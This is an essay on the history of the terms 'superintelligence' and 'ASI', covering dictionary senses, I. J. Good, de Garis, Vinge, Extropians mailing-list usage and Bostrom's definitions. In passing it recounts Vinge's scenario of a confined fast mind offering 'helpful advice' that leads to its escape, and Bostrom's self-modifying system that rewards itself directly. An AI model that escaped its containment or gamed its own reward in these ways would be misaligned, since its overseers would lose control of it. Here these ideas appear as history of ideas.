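# The Origin and Spread of the Terms "Superintelligence" and "ASI"

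## What the terms mean and how a first use is established

A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human intelligence across nearly all fields. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is one that is a machine or a software system. The earliest known use of the noun "superintelligence", from 1822, referred to God. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, a post on a University of Nottingham blog, traced the word through the Oxford English Dictionary (OED) and a newspaper archive. The first English news item she found that contained it was a 1977 review of a science-fiction novel about a self-aware computer program. In the 1990s people on internet mailing lists applied the word to machines that might really be built, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it. Writers also put "artificial" in front of it and shortened the phrase to ASI, but no one has found good evidence of who did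 either first.

### The terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the broadest term. United States law defines it as a machine-based system that works toward goals set by people and produces predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. This definition covers spam filters. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is AI that is good at one task or a few, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an August 2026 opinion column in Yicai Global, defines AGI by its ability to generalise between domains. Researchers adopted the term AGI in the early 2000s. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that it once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. Tim Urban's 2015 explainer on the blog Wait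 But Why introduced many readers to ANI, AGI and ASI together, as three successive levels.

A haulage firm can illustrate the difference between narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. The firm's route-planning software is narrow AI. It finds the quickest order for forty deliveries, probably faster than any dispatcher could, but it cannot answer a customer's complaint or read the lease on the depot. An AGI could plan the routes, reply to the complaint, keep the books and learn new tax rules, about as well as a competent person in each job. A superintelligent system would do all of this better than the best dispatcher, lawyer and accountant, and could also redesign the lorries' engines and outdo leading researchers in medicine. The route planner is not superintelligent, even though it beats people at its one task, because it lacks this breadth.

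Dictionaries define the term more loosely. Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligence* covers anything that exceeds people either in overall intelligence or on just one measure of it, so the route planner might qualify. Its second sense, an extraordinarily high degree of intelligence, could apply to a gifted teenager. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes the route planner because it requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field".

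The word "superintelligence" doesn't specify what kind of thing the intellect is. Bostrom has also considered biological routes, such as selecting embryos for intelligence, and collective ones, in which many minds work together as one very capable system. Adding "artificial" excludes those cases, but most people who write about AI drop the adjective because the context makes it clear that they mean a machine. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, uses another variant, "artificial general superintelligence", alongside ASI.

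Since September 2026 the word has had a second, official meaning in the United States. President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super" (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). An executive order on 29 September instructed the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same scope that the law already gave AI, so a federal memo would call the haulage firm's route planner Super Intelligence, although it is far from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The technology industry usually writes the term as one word and the order writes it as two (Giella 2026, *Trump's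 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), which helps a little in telling the meanings apart. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used the older meaning when he said that Congress would not adopt "SI" except for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

### The AI-risk writers

Much of the vocabulary comes from a fairly small group of people who debate in books, papers and posts whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In the 1990s they were mostly transhumanists, who hoped that technology would let people outgrow their biological limits. One group, the Extropians, ran a mailing list that discussed machine superintelligence. In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge supplied a central idea, the "Singularity", the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and the future becomes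 hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on such lists, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It first aimed to speed up the development of AI and turned to the risks only around 2005. That year Bostrom, who had joined the same discussions, set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and brought the subject into academic philosophy. The debate later spread to companies that build AI, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to public campaigns. In 2023 many senior researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Singularity Institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its present position, set out in *The Problem* (2024), is that the leading companies aim to build AI that can do anything a human can, and that smarter-than-human AI this decade would bring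 "an unprecedented catastrophe".

### Using, defining, abbreviating and popularising

The question "who came up with ASI?" can refer to four different acts, and a different person may have performed each one. First use is the first time anyone wrote or said the term in the relevant sense. Definition means stating what the term covers, which may happen years after the first use, or never. Abbreviation means shortening the phrase to its initials. Popularisation means getting large numbers of other people to use the term.

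The history of "bit", the basic unit of information, shows that the first person known to use a term may not be the one who defines or popularizes it. On 9 January 1947 the statistician John W. Tukey shortened "binary digit" to "bit" in a memo at Bell Labs. Claude Shannon then used the word in a paper published in two parts in July and October 1948. According to *Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication"*, an entry on the site History of Information, that paper introduced "bit" into the literature and gave it its current meaning. On this evidence, Tukey made the abbreviation and the first known use of it, while Shannon defined the word and brought it to a wide readership. People still confuse these contributions. MIT's *Information Theory* page, for example, says Shannon's paper "coined" the term, although the paper itself credits Tukey.

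A single dated document can establish that a term was used, defined or abbreviated, but showing that it was popularised requires counts over time. Those counts can mislead. Nerlich found that the largest jump in Google searches for "superintelligence" came in 2020, when a film of that name came out, so the jump is weak evidence of wider discussion of AI. In books, the word's frequency rose sharply from around 2014, the year Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. That timing fits the view that the book popularised the word, but frequency data cannot show where individual writers learned it.

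### How historians date a word

Historians of words search books, newspapers and archives for the earliest text that contains a term, check the text's date and read the passage to see what the writer meant. According to the OED, quoted in The National Archives' *You read it here first*, a new dictionary entry depends on a large body of published, preferably printed, citations.

"Software" is a useful case because people have made many mistakes about its origin. When Tukey died in 2000, a *New York Times* headline said he had coined the word. The claim rested on research by Fred Shapiro, a librarian at Yale Law School, who had found "software" in a 1958 article by Tukey. Shapiro (2000) corrected the newspaper in *Coinage of "Software" & NY Times*, a post to a mailing list for students of American English. He wrote that 1958 was the earliest known use and that someone else might have used the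 word before then.

The programmer Paul Niquette says that he used "software" in 1953, before Tukey. Shapiro (2024), in *Antedating of "Software" (OED 2.b.)*, dismisses this as "wholly unsubstantiated", and a recollection with no document from the time does not count as a first use. *Tukey Applies the Term "Software" within the Context of Computing* reproduces a printed passage from 1956 in which Richard Carhart, writing about the reliability of missile systems, refers to "hardware and software (people)", meaning the staff. Science News mentions an example from 1850 in which "soft-ware" was garbage that would decompose. Neither text uses the word in its computing sense, so neither replaces Tukey's as the first use.

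The same rule applies to "superintelligence", where a dictionary date can easily mislead. Merriam-Webster gives a date of about 1822 for the sense "an entity that surpasses humans", which it illustrates with a sentence by Bostrom and the phrase "machine superintelligence". But the 1822 text that Nerlich cites from the OED concerns "the Divine Superintelligence", so the date is correct for the word but not for its use about machines.

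A text that describes the idea without using the term does not count as a first use. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass humans in every intellectual activity. Many people now call his subject superintelligence or ASI, but they are applying those labels retrospectively, so Good is a source of the idea and not a user of the term.

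Finally, the evidence for a first use has to be the text that contains it. In a post titled *an antedating "how to"?*, a teacher who once offered students extra credit for finding uses earlier than the OED's dates complained that some submitted another dictionary's date as proof.

### Why a first known use is provisional

Merriam-Webster describes its "First Known Use" dates as the earliest written or printed use its editors have found, and expects to revise many of them. *Dates and Dating of Sources and Entries* (2020), an essay on the site Wordorigins, explains the two main reasons for caution. Most terms begin in speech, which leaves no record. Also, most printed text has not been digitized, and the text that has been is spread across separate databases, many of them behind paywalls.

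The first dates in the OED often change when editors revise an entry. *Antedating (in) the Oxford English Dictionary* (Williams, 2023) compares first dates in the 1989 edition with those in about 96,000 entries revised since 2000. In the early years of the revision, the editors found an earlier date for roughly 40 per cent of entries. By the middle of 2013 the figure had reached 66 per cent, and it has stayed above 60 since. Williams attributes most of the increase to large searchable collections such as Google Books, which held ten million volumes by 2010. Between 12 and 15 per cent of revised entries received a later first date, for example because an editor decided that the old quotation did not illustrate the word.

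Some of the corrections are large. As part of its work for 2025, the Oxford English Dictionary moved the first known use of "tooth fairy" from 1977 back to 1908. Most corrections are smaller. In the early 2000s, more than four in five of the earlier dates that Williams counted moved a word back by less than fifty years, and very old words are more likely to be redated than recent ones. The date for a modern term such as ASI will probably not move by decades, but even a five-year change could give the credit to someone else, because the possible first users were all writing at about the same time.

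Historians can sometimes date the coinage of a technical term exactly, because scientists tend to point out when they use an expression that their readers will not know, as the Wordorigins essay notes. This is only partly true of the vocabulary of superintelligence, because much of the early discussion took place in emails and on personal web pages, where people abbreviated freely and explained little. Some of those pages have disappeared, and a search of printed books will miss the rest.

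### Searching for "ASI"

The abbreviation is harder to trace than the word. Merriam-Webster gives no first-use dates for abbreviations, so there is no ready-made date to test. The letters also have many other meanings. Dictionary.com defines *ASI* as an airspeed indicator, and its recent example sentences include two about superintelligence, two about the Archaeological Survey of India and one about a forestry contractor called ASI Arden Solutions. The Adam Smith Institute, the Italian Space Agency and the assistant sub-inspectors of several police forces share the initials.

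Adding "computer" to the search does not solve this, because ASI also stands for "asynchronous serial interface" in broadcasting and "automatic semicolon insertion" in the programming language JavaScript. A raw count of "ASI" in books or news is therefore a nearly worthless measure of interest in superintelligence. A result counts as evidence only if the surrounding text spells out "artificial superintelligence" or leaves no doubt that the writer means it.

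### Main steps, 1822 to 2026

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1822 | Earliest known use of "superintelligence", for God |
| 1839 | Earliest OED date for the sense of spiritual or paranormal insight |
| c. 1876 | Earliest OED date for the sense of great intellectual power |
| 1965 | I. J. Good publishes his paper on the "ultraintelligent machine" |
| 1977 | A review of a novel about a self-aware program uses "superintelligence", the earliest news item Nerlich found |
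| 1981 | A news item discusses a coming debate on "creating superintelligence" |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge publishes his essay on the Singularity |
| 1998 | Nick Bostrom publishes a definition of superintelligence |
| 2013 | James Barrat publishes *Our Final Invention* |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
| 2015 | Tim Urban explains ANI, AGI and ASI on Wait But Why |
| 2023 | OpenAI's leaders publish recommendations on governing superintelligence |
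| 2024 | Ilya Sutskever co-founds the company Safe Superintelligence |
| 2025 | Meta creates Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 2026 | A US executive order replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage |

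## The word superintelligence and its rivals up to 1993

English writers had used the noun "superintelligence" for about 150 years before the earliest known text that applies it to a computer. By then, writers already had other names for machines more intelligent than humans, and the most influential was I. J. Good's "ultraintelligent machine".

### The dictionary senses

Nerlich's post lists the OED's three senses of the noun. In the oldest, from 1822, a superintelligence is a being, usually a spiritual one or one alien to humankind, and in particular God as the designer of the world. In the second, from 1839, it is the capacity to grasp what lies beyond normal human understanding through spiritual or paranormal insight. The third, from about 1876, is greater than normal intelligence. Nerlich gives two of the OED's later quotations, both about people. A writer in 1916 sneered at the Germans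 for their belief in "their super-intelligence and their Kultur", and the most recent quotation, from 2007, describes film nerds who are good at science or computing. None of the three senses is specifically about machines, although Nerlich thinks talk of AI has lately brought the word back towards its religious meaning.

Merriam-Webster gives two senses. One matches the OED's sense of 1822, without the theology, and the other matches its sense of about 1876. Merriam-Webster omits the OED's sense of spiritual insight. Both dictionaries date the word to about 1822, but this is weak confirmation because Merriam-Webster's editors may have relied on the same text as the OED's editors.

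Writers imagined greater-than-human minds in people before they imagined them in computers. The science-fiction author Ted Chiang writes in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* (2025) that critics generally treat J. D. Beresford's 1911 novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* as the first fiction on the subject. Its main character is a boy born with an enormous head and an ordinary body. In a passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily reprints, Chiang argues that nobody could have conceived such a character much earlier, because readers of Darwin first had to think of evolution as a line that might continue past humanity, and Francis Galton and Alfred Binet had to make intelligence seem measurable. Galton published *Hereditary Genius* in 1869, a few years before the OED's first example of the third sense, so the same change in thinking may lie behind both. Chiang applies the word "superintelligence"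 to the boy retrospectively.

### The earliest known uses about machines

Nerlich searched for the word in Nexis, a database of news articles. Her first result was the 1977 review of *Michaelmas*, a novel by Algis Budrys about a newsman who secretly controls world events through Domino, a self-aware AI. Domino began as a modest telephone device and grew until it could enter any electronic equipment. The reviewer praised Budrys for being able "to posit superintelligence" and to dramatize it convincingly. The word most likely refers to Domino, though the sentence does not name it.

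The 1981 article was about real machines. It announced a "coming debate on 'creating superintelligence'" and predicted that in decades or centuries people would have to decide whether to build extremely intelligent machines, which some would see as a threat to the survival of the species and others as the next stage of human evolution. The inner quotation marks suggest that the journalist was repeating someone else's phrase, perhaps a researcher's, but Nerlich does not identify a speaker. If so, the word was in use in discussions of AI before the article appeared.

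No earlier use of the noun about computers has been found, but 1977 is not a safe starting date. Nexis holds few newspapers from before the late 1970s, so earlier uses may be missing from it. A search for the single word can also miss "super-intelligence", the spelling in the 1916 quotation. An earlier example seems most likely in novels, science-fiction magazines and technical reports from the 1950s and 1960s, which a news database doesn't cover.

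Both texts use "superintelligence" without an article, as the name of a quality like strength. The later technical definition refers to a particular intellect, which is grammatically closer to the 1822 use of the word for a divine being.

### Good's "ultraintelligent machine"

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. He also published an essay on the social implications of AI in 1962, so the term may have reached print before 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, though the timeline uses the later phrase "machine superintelligence".

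Good's argument depends mainly on the word "all" in the definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity also far surpasses them at designing machines. If people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

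This reasoning has a gap. Good compares the machine with any single person, but a large team with its own computers would presumably build the first such machine, and a machine might beat each member of the team without beating the team as a whole.

Good needed a separate term because he thought human-level machines were the wrong thing to argue about. In August 1962 B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also thought Bowden had overlooked what would happen next. Citing an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million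 to the world, Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes", though he noted that it was uncertain whether that value would be positive or negative.

Good's definition covers only machines, whereas Bostrom's later definition leaves open whether the intellect is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue (Bostrom 1997, an early version of the paper he published the following year). Good also requires superiority in all intellectual activities, while Bostrom requires it in practically every field, so a system that outdid everyone at everything except poetry would meet only Bostrom's definition. Because that one exception could be machine design, the argument for an intelligence explosion needs an extra premise under Bostrom's definition, that the system is better than humans at designing machines.

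In another respect, Bostrom may require more than Good, because he lists social skills among the relevant fields and it is unclear whether Good would have counted tact or charm as an intellectual activity. Both men require a wide margin over people, so a machine only slightly better than the best humans would not meet either definition.

Good joked that some whales, as well as machines, might be ultraintelligent, noting an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's. He also used the noun "ultraintelligence", and called a machine "ultraparallel" if a great many of its parts work at once.

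### The name in magazines, 1968 to 1978

Good's paper came out in a technical series, *Advances in Computers*. Many more people could read his term in the December 1968 issue of Playboy, which carried *The Mind of the Machine* by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. Clarke wrote that once machines became intelligent they would improve themselves, in generations that might last only a few months, and that "the merely intelligent machine will swiftly give way to the ultraintelligent machine". He used the word in Good's sense and credited him by name.

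Clarke quoted Good's line about the last invention but left out the condition that the machine be docile. He raised the danger another way. Good had compared building such a machine to playing with fire, which had once helped people keep the other animals at bay. Clarke answered that this time we might be the "other animals".

Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, described the same prospect without Good's term. Clarke quotes him on "intellectually superior beings". *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes a bolder forecast. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. It would reach genius level a few months after it began to educate itself, and a few months later its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky called such machines "immense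 mentalities", but five years after Good's definition he still used no technical name for them.

A decade after Clarke, the term appeared in Time magazine with a weaker meaning. In the 1978 essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, Robert Jastrow, director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, predicted that an intelligence "built out of silicon" would begin to match the human brain in the 1990s. By then, he wrote, "ultra-intelligent machines" would be working in partnership with the best human minds, combining brute reasoning power with human intuition.

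Good had thought that this kind of close partnership between people and computers might produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine existed. A machine that still depended on people for intuition would not meet his definition, because it would not surpass all human intellectual activities. Jastrow seems to have used the word loosely, for a very powerful computer. He may never have read Good's definition, since "ultra-" is a common enough prefix for two writers to attach it to "intelligent" independently.

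### Moravec and human equivalence

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978), a roboticist then at Stanford, compared the computing power of machines with that of the human brain. He defined a device's computing power as log₂N / t, where N is the number of equally likely states the device can change to next and t is the time one change takes. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which gave 40 trillion bits per second. The PDP-10, a computer that many researchers used, processed about 10 million. Moravec put the gap at roughly a million to one, and he got a similar figure by comparing computer vision with the human visual system.

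His vocabulary fits this method. He wrote of "human equivalent" computers and of machines with "human or above human intelligence", terms that place machines on a scale relative to the human brain. He expected a ten-million-dollar computer with enough power for human equivalence by the start of the twenty-first century, and truly smart machines by 2010. "Above human", however, covers machines slightly better than us as well as vastly better ones, and Good had wanted to name only the second kind.

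Eight years later, *Ramifications of Artificial Intelligence* (1986), an article in Christianity Today, reported that Moravec's vision of the future included "superintelligent beings that replace humans". The wording is the magazine's and may not be Moravec's own, but it shows that by 1986 a religious magazine for general readers was using the adjective "superintelligent" without explaining it.

### De Garis's "artilect"

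By 1989 Hugo de Garis was writing about the "artilect", a blend of "artificial" and "intellect". *Artilect*, an entry on the English vocabulary site World Wide Words, says he apparently coined the word. De Garis, who later led a group in Kyoto that tried to build artificial brains, used it for a machine that can think. All artilects were by definition highly intelligent, but he reserved Good's adjective, "ultra intelligent", for those orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

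He also made freedom from human control part of the definition of "artilect." Good had held that an ultraintelligent machine might or might not be docile. De Garis accepted that people would build obedient machines with real signs of intelligence, but he refused to call them artilects. He worried about machines that would redesign themselves by trial and error, somewhat as evolution does, with results people could not foresee. He expected whether to allow this to become the dominant political question of the twenty-first century. "Cosmists" would want to let artilects evolve freely, while "Terras" would want humans to remain the dominant species on Earth.

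The word "artilect" was still in use ten years later. World Wide Words quotes examples from the Independent in November 1999 and the Daily Telegraph in December, where it appeared in quotation marks. By then it also had a much weaker meaning. The site defines artilects as devices that show autonomous learning behaviour, and it links the revival of interest in thinking machines partly to Aibo, Sony's toy dog. Under that definition, a robot that learned its way around a living room could be an artilect. The Independent's writer meant something far more powerful, and had to add that artilects could be trillions of trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than humans.

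### Vinge's "superhuman intelligence"

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create "superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. English writers had used "superhuman" since at least 1633, so Vinge had no need to define it.

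He did need a broad term, because he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do the same.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

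Good's phrase fits the first of these and perhaps part of the second, but not a person with an improved brain. Vinge took the other routes seriously and thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely an easier route than building AI from nothing.

Vinge used "singularity" to name the event, not the intellect that causes it. He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a tribute published in 1958, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. Vinge himself considered the arrival of superhuman minds essential, and he argued that without it people would get only a glut of technology they never properly absorbed.

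Vinge also quoted Good's definition and the argument for an intelligence explosion, but thought Good had not followed the argument to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

The word "superintelligence" also appears in the essay, in a passage about whether people could keep such a machine locked up. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to escape. Vinge calls this fast-thinking form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, not just a faster one. To explain the difference, he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed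 for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. Bostrom later used "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, only much faster.

Vinge then remarks that most speculations about superintelligence seem to be based on the weak version. He does not define the word or present it as new, and he assumes that people were already speculating about the subject. In 1993 he evidently expected his audience to understand "superintelligence" as a general word for minds above the human level. It was not yet his preferred term, and he used his own names for the distinctions he cared about.

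### Why "ultraintelligent" and "artilect" did not last

Clarke and Jastrow had both used "ultraintelligent" in their own predictions, but Vinge used it only when he quoted Good or referred to Good's machine. These few examples are consistent with the word changing from a general term into one associated with Good. Bostrom later defined "superintelligence" instead.

The reasons for this have to be inferred. Scope is a better explanation than the lack of a noun, since Good had supplied "ultraintelligence" himself. Good had defined a machine, while Vinge and then Bostrom wanted to discuss minds of any origin, so a writer who took up Good's term would have had to change its definition first. "Superintelligence" had no technical definition, so writers could give it whatever scope they needed. Familiarity probably helped too. Readers already knew "superhuman", and "superintelligence" was in the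 language, although the OED's frequency chart shows that it was rather rare and became only gradually more common between 1920 and 2010.

"Artilect" had different weaknesses. Readers couldn't guess its meaning, and anyone who only wanted a short noun for a thinking machine could say "an AI". The word also didn't indicate how intelligent the machine was, which is why the Independent's writer had to spell out the scale. De Garis probably also put some people off by tying the word to uncontrollable machines and to his forecast of a struggle between Cosmists and Terras. A researcher who expected obedient machines could call them ultraintelligent in Good's sense, but they would not have been artilects as de Garis used the word.

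## How mailing lists and Nick Bostrom gave superintelligence a definition, 1996 to 2003

On 27 September 1996 Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied to a member of the Extropians mailing list who had asked how an "SI" differed from a corporation. In *Re: Darwinian extropy*, Bostrom (1996) wrote that he thought people had introduced "SI", for "Synthetic Intelligence", because unlike "AI" it left open whether the intelligence would work on the principles of classical AI, which mostly meant programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. "Synthetic" also covered a machine mind based on a neural network or a simulated brain.

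Bostrom added that members had been using "SI" for something more specific, an entity very much more intelligent than humans or existing groups of humans. He wrote that, strictly, they should have called this ">SI" or ">AI". On the list, ">" meant roughly "beyond", so ">H" was a transhuman. Alternatively, they could let "SI" stand for "Super Intelligence", which he said "would be convenient".

The letters would stay the same, but the meaning would change, because "synthetic" describes where a mind comes from and "super" describes how capable it is. An artificial mind about as clever as a mouse would be a synthetic intelligence but not a superintelligence. A person with a vastly improved brain might be superintelligent without being synthetic.

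### Earlier uses of SI on the list

The earliest known use of "SI" on the list came a month before Bostrom's explanation. On 26 August 1996, Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, the group's organisation, warned in *Re: Thinking about the future* that humans could be at risk "if AI/SIs have no regard for our interests" (More, 1996). He did not spell out the abbreviation, so he probably expected readers to know it, and someone may well have used it earlier. The next day Anders Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, also used "SIs" without explanation in a reply under the same title (Sandberg, 1996).

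Another member, Dan Clemmensen, explained on 31 August 1996 that he used "SI" rather than "AI" because his argument did not depend on exactly what the SI was (Clemmensen 1996, *Re: The SI That Ate Chicago*). He expected the first SI to begin as some kind of collaboration between a human and a computer, which few people would have called an AI. This supports Bostrom's account of why members wanted a second term, although Clemmensen did not say what the S stood for.

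*Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), last updated on 20 April, used ">Web" for an intelligence that would arise from people and computers on the internet, and "S" for whatever it would grow into after the Singularity. The paper did not use "SI". Clemmensen may have picked up that abbreviation between April and August, but his usage alone cannot show when the rest of the list adopted it.

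By early September members were already using SI to mean superintelligence. When Eric Watt Forste wrote about an ambitious "superintelligence", Clemmensen replied on 4 September with an example about "an SI". A few days later Sandberg, quoted in Clemmensen's post of 10 September, argued that people were unlikely to get SI before "merely HI", or HI before subhuman intelligence. HI presumably meant human-level intelligence, so SI must have meant something above it. Bostrom was therefore describing a change of meaning that had largely happened. But the vocabulary was still unsettled. On 9 September Robbins (1996) wrote about the motivations of a future "hyperintelligence".

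Two years later Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) made the new reading explicit in *Singularity Analysis*, telling readers that he abbreviated "superintelligence" to "SI". By January 1999 the abbreviation was familiar enough for a list member, Brown (1999), to use it in the title *Intelligence, IE, and SI*.

### Bostrom's definition of 1997

Bostrom (1997) also used the full word in *Superintelligences' motivation*, a January post that imagined a superintelligence with complete knowledge of its own workings and complete power to change them. He called such a system "autopotent". If its makers rewarded it with pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would see that it could switch on the pleasure directly, and would lose interest in physics. He concluded that its final goal would have to be something outside itself, such as the solution to the problem. By July Sandberg (1997) had included "autopotent"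 in his list of terms in *Re: REQUEST: Singularity Glossary*, so a new word could enter the group's vocabulary within six months.

The January post did not define superintelligence. The definition that later writers cite comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, version 1.1 of which is dated 10 December 1997. Bostrom defined a superintelligence there as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", such as social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity.

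The definition compares a system with the best human brains, so beating the average person at everything would not be enough. Bostrom presumably meant the best brains in each field, since no single person is the best at everything. His 1996 post had also required an SI to be far more intelligent than existing groups of humans, but he dropped that condition in 1997, leaving only the comparison with individuals. A machine could therefore meet the later definition even if a laboratory with a thousand scientists still did better research.

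Bostrom's definition covers "practically every field", and his examples show that this includes more than the subjects computers were already good at. A machine that proved theorems brilliantly but could not tell when it had offended someone would fail on social skills. But Bostrom gave no number for "much" or "practically", so two people could accept his definition and still disagree about whether a particular system met it.

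Bostrom's definition did not specify what the intellect had to be made of, which suited transhumanist readers. In *FAQ: superintelligence*, a draft answer for an FAQ on transhumanism, Bostrom (1998) wrote that transhumanists tend to want to become superintelligences themselves. They hoped to do it by gradually augmenting their brains with drugs, wearable computers and eventually implants, or by "uploading", copying a mind into a computer. If he had defined a superintelligence as a machine, people who improved their own brains would not have counted.

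*Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997) similarly describes a superintelligence as a cognitive system that "drastically outperforms the best present-day humans in every way". This is stricter than the December definition, because a system that was weak in one subject would not qualify. It also compares the system with present-day humans, so people who later enhanced themselves would not raise the standard. The essay dates from April 1997, but Bostrom revised it in October 1997 and September 1998, so it is unclear which wording came first.

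### What the paper tried to predict

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* was mainly a forecast. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and he began by estimating the brain's computing power. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, and about 100 signals a second at each synapse, with about 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Hans Moravec had reached a lower figure, 10¹⁴, by comparing the human retina with programs that detect edges in images.

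The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could do 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. That speed would have to double about six times to reach the lower figure and about sixteen times to reach the higher one. Bostrom calculated that if speeds doubled every twelve to eighteen months, supercomputers would pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024.

Both figures are for a machine equal to a human brain. Bostrom never estimated how much computing power a superintelligence would need, and "much smarter" was too vague to base a calculation on. He instead used a feedback argument like I. J. Good's to claim that superintelligence would follow human-level AI before very long, because AI would help to build better AI. He added that people could copy skills from one artificial intellect to another and combine the best of several into one, which they cannot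 do with human experts.

Bostrom had not yet settled on one word. In the same paper he used Hugo de Garis's term when he wrote about programming "the artilect" as one programs a child, by educating it. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he also used ">AI" for superhuman artificial intelligence. Both terms refer only to machines, so neither would have suited the broad definition.

### Weak and strong superintelligence

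The FAQ draft, which Bostrom posted to the list on 4 August 1998, changed "much smarter than" to "greatly outperforms", shifting the emphasis to what a system can do. He also stated that the definition left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

The draft also distinguished two kinds of superintelligence. Weak superintelligence would come from running a human-like mind faster. Bostrom's example was an uploaded person whose mind runs a thousand times as fast as a biological brain. In one day, it would do about 2.7 years of thinking.

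Strong superintelligence is also better in quality. To show why speed might not be enough, Bostrom wrote that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. He added that some people think there could similarly be minds that no human brain could match, however fast it ran. He did not say where the distinction came from, but it probably came from Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, which had used the same example to distinguish "weak" from "strong superhumanity".

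The argument shows that a mind can gain speed without gaining quality, but it does not establish that any mind is as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Unlike dogs, people can write down intermediate steps, check them and learn new methods. A human mind with enough time and paper might therefore slowly reach conclusions that a better mind would reach at once. Bostrom acknowledged that the line between weak and strong superintelligence might not be clear-cut.

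It is also doubtful that every weak superintelligence would meet his own definition. An uploaded mathematician might get through decades of work in a fortnight, but an uploaded biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow, and speeding up a tactless person might not make them more tactful. In a note to *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom warned that simply copying a human brain and running it a million times faster in an ordinary environment would not work. The outside world would seem a million times slower, which would cause psychological problems and make sensory input hard to interpret.

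Vinge discussed the same case in September 1998, in a debate about his idea of the Singularity that the economist Robin Hanson had organised on the Extropians list. In *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Vinge says that faster uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", although to outsiders they would be superhuman in a way. On that view, whether a fast upload counts as superintelligent depends on whether one judges the mind itself or how much it does in a day.

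### Whether corporations are superintelligent

The question that prompted Bostrom's explanation in 1996 came up again in the 1998 debate. Damien Sullivan, a member of the list, argued that much of what people expected from the Singularity had already happened. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, he wrote, so "we can already produce superintelligences" that make things too complex for a single mind. The chief executive of a large company is only human, but acts on an enormous amount of other people's work. Another member, Doug Bailey, asked, "Are we SIs?"

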